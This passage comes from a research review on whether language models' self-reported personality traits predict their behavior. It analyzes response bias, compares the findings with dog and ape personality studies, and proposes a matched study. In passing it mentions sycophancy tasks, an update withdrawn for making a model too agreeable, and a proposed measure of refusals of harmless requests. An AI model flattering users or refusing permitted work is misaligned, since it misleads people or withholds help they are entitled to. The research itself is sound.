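Here *m* is the middle of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is the response bias and ε is random error. The value of *k* is 1 if agreeing with the statement indicates more of the trait and −1 if it indicates less. Statements with *k* = −1 are called reverse-keyed.

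The Big Five questionnaire in the study includes "I worry about things", which indicates neuroticism, and "I keep my cool", which indicates its opposite. The respondents in the table are invented. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and make no random errors.

| Respondent | Trait | Bias | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism, first statement only | Neuroticism, both statements |
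|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier without bias | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A model that favors high numbers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A model that favors low numbers | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Judging by the first statement alone, the model that favors high numbers looks as neurotic as the worrier, and the two models seem very different. The second statement shows the problem, because someone who worries a lot should not also agree that they keep their cool. Reversing the answer to the second statement (4 becomes 2) and averaging the two answers gives both models a score of 3, which is their actual level of the trait.

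The same reasoning works for a large group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the worried statements will agree less with the calm ones, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in response bias, the correlation will be positive. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 among 20,993 people and 0.68 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues convert this correlation, *r*, into the share of the differences that is due to response bias:

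$$\text{share due to bias} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

This gives 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. Five of the models answered every statement with the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

A score made up mostly of response bias is unlikely to predict behavior, because a preference for high numbers has no obvious connection to whether a model gives in to a user or follows a plan. Suppose a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed statements and bias accounts for 85 percent of the variance in scores between models. Even if the trait completely determined behavior, the score would correlate with behavior at no more than 0.39 (the square root of 0.15). A true correlation of 0.50 between trait and behavior would appear as 0.19. Repeating the questions would not help,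 because the bias is stable.

Response bias could also create a false match. In the card game, the model answers with a number from 0 to 32, so a model that favors high numbers might both rate itself as adventurous and turn over many cards. Meyer and colleagues found response bias in behavioral tasks as well as in questionnaires. In a choice between two gambles, for example, a model may favor the option labeled B whether it is the safe or the risky one.

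Their results also cast doubt on high internal consistency, which researchers normally take as a sign of a good questionnaire. Across 29 scales and tasks, models' answers looked less consistent the closer the share of reverse-keyed items came to half (a correlation of −0.95). Internal consistency was between 0.85 and 0.96 with few or no such items, but fell to about zero or below with a balanced set. The correlation was much weaker in people (−0.41).

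But response bias does not explain all the failed predictions. If a share *q* of the statements is reverse-keyed, the equation implies that the average score, apart from random error, is:

$$\text{score} = \theta + (1 - 2q)\,b$$

When half the statements are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels. Big Five questionnaires usually come fairly close to this balance, so their scores contain much less bias than the 81 to 90 percent might suggest. A more likely problem is that models' scores hardly differ once the bias cancels. In Meyer and colleagues' data, most models scored near the middle of the scale on every trait, and a questionnaire cannot predict differences in behavior from such similar scores.

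Response bias also matters less when researchers compare runs of the same model, as Han's and Kocielnik's teams did, than when they compare different models, as in the studies by Contreras and by Zhao and colleagues. If a model adds one point to its answers in every run, the correlation across those runs stays the same.

The panel may also exaggerate the problem for the strongest models. Half of the open models are small, with no more than about 7.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ten proprietary models, which include versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average as the open ones (0.23 against 0.48). Their bias was still well above the 0.09 for the average of all the people, although averaging over people cancels some of their individual biases. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not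 statistically significant.

Meyer and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have dispositions. Statements such as "I like to go to parties" may not apply to a program, and a questionnaire written for models might reveal differences that questionnaires written for humans do not. Contreras wrote one, but its scores did not predict most of what observers saw. Other researchers infer a model's tendencies from its judgments of more than 100,000 words, or from its open-ended answers to many rewordings of the same claim, and they estimate response bias separately.

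Kocielnik and colleagues worded all the statements in their specific questions positively, but they had each model rate two strategies, which are opposites in three of the four tasks. A model that agrees with everything will rate loss-averse and gain-seeking play equally highly, so its ratings cannot predict which one it will choose. Response bias is therefore unlikely to explain the positive correlations in the card game and the sycophancy task, although the sycophancy correlation disappeared in a new conversation.

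## Comparing the animal and language-model findings on equal terms

Owners' ratings of dogs in the park correlated at 0.27 on average with strangers' ratings of the dogs' behavior. Language models' self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.07 with energetic behavior in their work logs. But the two studies differ in so many ways that the gap is hard to interpret. The table compares the designs of several studies.

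| Study | Who judges the traits | What counts as an individual | How researchers record behavior | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosling, Kwan and John | Each dog's owner | A dog (78) | Strangers rate one session | Correlation across dogs |
| Uher and Asendorpf | Four or five keepers | An ape (20) | Observers code repeated tests | Correlation across apes |
| Contreras | The model itself | A model (25) | People and other models rate replies | Correlation across models |
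| Zhao and colleagues | The model itself | A model (about 65) | Programs label actions and count words in logs | Correlation across models |
| Yang and colleagues | The model itself | A model (14) | A model scores choices in scenarios | Average squared gap |
| Han and colleagues | The model itself | One run of a model (27 for each of 12 models) | Programs score four tasks | Share of effects with the expected sign |
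| Kocielnik and colleagues | The model itself | One run of a model (54 for each of 11 models) | Programs score four tasks | Average of each model's own correlation |

### Judges, individuals and statistics

The most important difference is whether the ratings are self-reports or come from others, because the two can disagree even in people. *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people's Big Five self-ratings correlated at only 0.36 with ratings by others. Even if models' self-reports fail to predict behavior, ratings by experienced users might still predict it.

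What counts as an individual is also less clear for language models than for animals. Han's and Kocielnik's teams mostly compared runs of the same model, which cannot show whether a model that calls itself cautious is more cautious than other models.

A run may become more like an individual if it keeps a memory. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each, without giving them a task. The program reset the island and the conversation every hour, but each agent kept its notes. The agents developed different habits. Eight reached the top of the island's tallest peak, while another never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures.

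That agent was also the only one whose notes lacked a jumping technique that the others used for climbing, so it may have differed from them in knowledge rather than in anything like temperament. Researchers could check by giving every agent the same notes on technique and seeing whether the differences remained. Running 100 such agents would be easier than finding 100 unrelated models, but it would only show how copies of one model come to differ.

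The statistics also need converting before they can be compared. Han and colleagues report that 52 percent of their significant effects had the sign expected from research on people. If every trait correlated with its matching behavior at 0.27, and a model's 27 runs were as informative as 27 separate animals, about 91 percent of all effects would have the expected sign, as would more than 99 percent of the significant ones. The 52 percent is therefore strong evidence against a correlation of that size across runs of one model, but it provides little evidence about differences between models, which are the relevant comparison for the animal studies.

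### What a near-zero correlation can rule out

One can calculate the plausible range for a correlation by converting it to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 with about 65 models, which corresponds to a *z* of 0.070 with a standard error of 0.127. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to *r* gives a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.31, which includes the dog average of 0.27. The interval for conscientiousness and planning (*r* = 0.12) runs from −0.13 to 0.35.

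The dog figures are uncertain too. Owners' and strangers' ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.32. If all 78 dogs took part, the difference between 0.32 and the models' 0.07 is not significant (*p* is about 0.13), so the two studies do not show that the link is weaker in models on this trait.

The same scale gives the number of individuals a study needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5 percent level, the formula is:

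$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.27 requires about 105 individuals, and detecting one of 0.35, the average for the ape adjectives, requires about 62. The next table treats each animal or model as one independent individual.

| Study | Individuals | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 12 models | 0.58 | 13% |
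| Yang and colleagues | 14 models | 0.53 | 15% |
| Contreras | 25 models | 0.40 | 25% |
| Konečná and colleagues | 27 langurs | 0.38 | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 65 models | 0.24 | 59% |
| Gosling, Kwan and John | 78 dogs | 0.22 | 67% |

None of these studies reaches 80 percent statistical power, so a single nonsignificant result in any of them is weak evidence that there is no link. Small animal studies have the same problem.

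The model results are, however, more informative together than separately. Contreras's five correlations between self-reports and human ratings average 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This interval excludes the dog figure of 0.27, even though the study had only 25 models, because averaging over five traits cancels some of the random error. Correcting for noise in the human ratings would raise the upper limit to about 0.27, but the dog figure is also uncorrected and would rise too. The raw figures are therefore the fairer comparison, as long as the strangers who rated the dogs were about as reliable as the people who rated the replies.

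The result for one of Zhao and colleagues' matched pairs also rules out a link of the size found in animals. Self-reported agreeableness correlated at −0.20 with writing words such as "please" and "we", with an interval from −0.42 to 0.05. This differs significantly from the correlation of 0.33 for affection in dogs (*p* is about 0.002). However, polite wording is a doubtful measure of agreeableness, so the result may reflect a poor pairing of trait and behavior.

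The matched pairs have similar averages across studies, at 0.09 in Contreras's, at most 0.03 in Zhao and colleagues' and −0.03 in Yang and colleagues'. Weighted by the number of models, the overall average is about 0.04. Even if all the pairs in a study were only as informative as a single pair, the interval around that average would run from about −0.16 to 0.24, with its upper end just below the dog average. The true interval may be somewhat wider, because some models appear in more than one study and many are related.

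Models' self-reports are therefore unlikely to correlate with behavior as strongly, on average, as the ratings of dogs did, but they may still do so for particular traits, with verbosity the best candidate. When Contreras analyzed each of the 20 requests separately, self-reported verbosity correlated with human ratings of verbosity at 0.22 on average, and the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20. The dog study found a correlation of about that size for a single short sample of behavior.

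### When others rate the model

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, replaced self-reports with informant ratings, but both the informants and the individuals they rated were copies of GPT-4o. They created 100 agents and instructed each to have a certain level, from 1 to 6, of every Big Five trait. Each agent was paired with 15 observers, five playing friends, five playing relatives and five playing people from work. Each pair talked in five everyday situations, and then the observer rated the agent on 50 statements. The observers' instructions did not include the agent's assigned trait levels.

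To check the ratings, 16 people each read five of the conversations and rated the agent on the same questionnaire.

| Trait | Instruction and self-report | Instruction and observers | Human raters and self-report | Human raters and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
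| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

With the instructions still in the prompt, the agents' self-reports matched those instructions almost perfectly but matched people's ratings of the conversations less well. One agent, Ethan, had instructions to be as disagreeable as possible, and he rated himself 1.7 out of 5 for agreeableness. But when a colleague asked for advice, he suggested dividing resources evenly and apologized for not being more help. Observers rated his agreeableness 3.0 on average.

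Human ratings correlated at 0.59 on average with the observers' ratings and at 0.37 with the self-reports. With only 16 human raters, a single correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant, so the observers' advantage is uncertain. The observers had no advantage for conscientiousness or extraversion.

Averaging ratings from more observers improved their match with the instructions, but the improvement mostly stopped after five to seven observers. Copies of one model probably share many errors, which averaging cannot remove. Fifteen people would be more likely to make different errors.

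Zou and colleagues used human informants. They made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each told to be extremely high or low on one Big Five trait and to do one of five jobs, such as interviewing a job applicant or planning a trip. Each of 500 people did a task with one chatbot and then rated its personality on 15 items. The chatbots also answered three personality questionnaires about themselves.

The gaps in the table are average differences between the high and low chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5, calculated from the means for each job.

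| Trait | Gap in self-reports | Gap in users' ratings | Correlation between self-reports and users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.20 |

Users could easily tell an agreeable chatbot from a disagreeable one, but they often missed differences in the other traits. For example, they rated tutors instructed to be extremely unconscientious 4.17 for conscientiousness and those instructed to be extremely conscientious 4.20, while the chatbots rated themselves 1.09 and 4.96. Perhaps a short lesson gives a tutor few chances to be careless, or perhaps GPT-4o did the job properly despite its instructions.

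Zou and colleagues call the correlations weak, but the average is 0.32, close to the 0.36 they cite for people. The extreme personas probably raised this average, while having only one user rate each chatbot lowered it. The similarity to the human figure therefore doesn't show that chatbots describe themselves as accurately as people do.

Expert raters can agree closely with models about a persona when its traits are obvious. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Human experts and three models rated 20 of the resulting texts on a standard observer questionnaire, and the experts did not know which persona had produced each text. Agreement between the two groups' average ratings was 0.95, with a wide interval of 0.57 to 0.99. The questionnaire has matching self-report and observer forms, which makes the two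 kinds of judgment easier to compare fairly.

All three studies gave models a personality and then measured how well others could recognize it. None tested whether the ratings predict separately recorded behavior. Zou and colleagues released their conversations, so other researchers could code the behavior in them, but the users' ratings are based on those same conversations.

Contreras comes closer, because he compared people's ratings of ordinary models with counts of words and phrases. Ratings of verbosity correlated about as well with the number of disclaimers (0.41) as with word count. These correlations are respectable compared with those in animal studies, but again the ratings and counts come from the same replies.

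The counts could also be misleading. Contreras tried to measure guardedness by counting phrases typical of refusals, but people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (−0.42), so he did not use the measure. The model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, about twice as strongly as people's ratings did. A study that used model judges as informants and word count as behavior would find a strong match, but mostly because the judges treated length as verbosity.

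No published study appears to have correlated experienced users' ratings of many models with behavior that other people coded from separate records.

### A matched study

Such a study is feasible, and much of the behavioral data it needs may already exist. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) put 60 models through identical scenes in which a user pushes back or makes things difficult, and coded what each model did. Its transcripts, definitions and labels are public. Models coded more consistently than people did for behavior that takes no special expertise to judge, and the paper reports how well model and human coders agreed on each code.

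For the ratings, researchers could recruit people who have used several of these models for months. Each person would rate every model they know well on a list of adjectives, from 1 to 7. The researchers could then adjust for a user who gives every model high scores. They can't make that adjustment when each owner rates only one dog.

The raters should not see the transcripts, and the coders should not see the ratings. Before comparing the two, the researchers would publish a short list of pairs like these:

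| Adjective | Behavior code |
|---|---|
| Firm | Share of scenes in which the model keeps its position after the user objects |
| Cautious | Share of harmless requests it refuses |
| Wordy | Average number of words in its replies to the same questions |
| Opinionated | Share of requests for advice in which it recommends one option |

The researchers would then report the correlation for every pair, whatever the result. Each model should also rate itself on the same adjectives. If users' ratings predicted the codes and self-reports did not, the problem would lie in the models' self-descriptions. If neither predicted them, the adjectives might be badly chosen, the scenes might be unlike ordinary use, or the models' behavior might be unstable. To test for unstable behavior, the researchers should split the scenes in half and check that the models rank similarly on each code in both halves.

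A study of 60 independent models could be large enough to detect a correlation between ratings and behavior. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, four users rate each model about as reliably as the hyena raters did (0.71), and the behavior codes have a reliability of 0.80. The expected observed correlation is then 0.38, and the study would have about an 85 percent chance of detecting it.

But models are not independent. A developer's models often share training data and methods, so they may resemble one another both in behavior and in how users rate them. If there are *m* models from each developer, the number of independent models that the sample is worth is roughly:

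$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_R\,\rho_B}$$

Here ρ<sub>R</sub> is the correlation between the ratings of two models from the same developer, and ρ<sub>B</sub> is the same correlation for their behavior. If both are 0.5, a sample of 60 models from 15 developers is equivalent to about 34 independent models, and the chance of detecting the link falls to about 60 percent. Adding versions from the same developers helps less than adding new developers. Zhao and colleagues had usable logs for 129 models before they dropped those that had done only one kind of job, so it is possible to find 105 models, though probably not 105 unrelated ones.

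Reputation could inflate the correlation between ratings and behavior for models, as it could for animals when keepers talk about them. *Conduct Under Pressure* describes opinions about models as folk knowledge that spreads through forums and reviews and is based on selectively remembered conversations. It also reports that a model's generation is related to whether it holds its position. A user who assumed that newer models behave differently could therefore rate many models correctly on "firm" without noticing anything about each one.

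Researchers could adapt the dog study's photograph control to measure this. They would tell a second group of people only each model's name, developer and release date, and ask them to guess its personality. If users' ratings still predicted behavior after controlling for these guesses, the users would have to know something beyond the model's reputation. As another check, researchers could compare models from the same developer and generation.

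Cloos and colleagues removed model names from transcripts before a model judged them, but coders may still recognize a model by its style. Zhao and colleagues found that the Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 often narrate their work with phrases such as "let me check". A coder who recognizes a model with a reputation for caution may be quicker to count an ambiguous reply as a refusal. Rewriting all the replies in one neutral style would help hide their source but would also destroy the evidence for traits such as wordiness. It would be simpler to ask coders to guess which model wrote each transcript, then check whether the correlations hold for transcripts whose model they could not identify.

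Finally, users and coders may be judging different systems under the same model name. Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it, and *Conduct Under Pressure* notes that at least one widely used update was withdrawn because it made the model too agreeable. A chat app may also add instructions that are missing when researchers access the model directly. The study would therefore need to record which version each person used and through which product. Otherwise, a user's accurate description could appear wrong because the coders had watched a different system.
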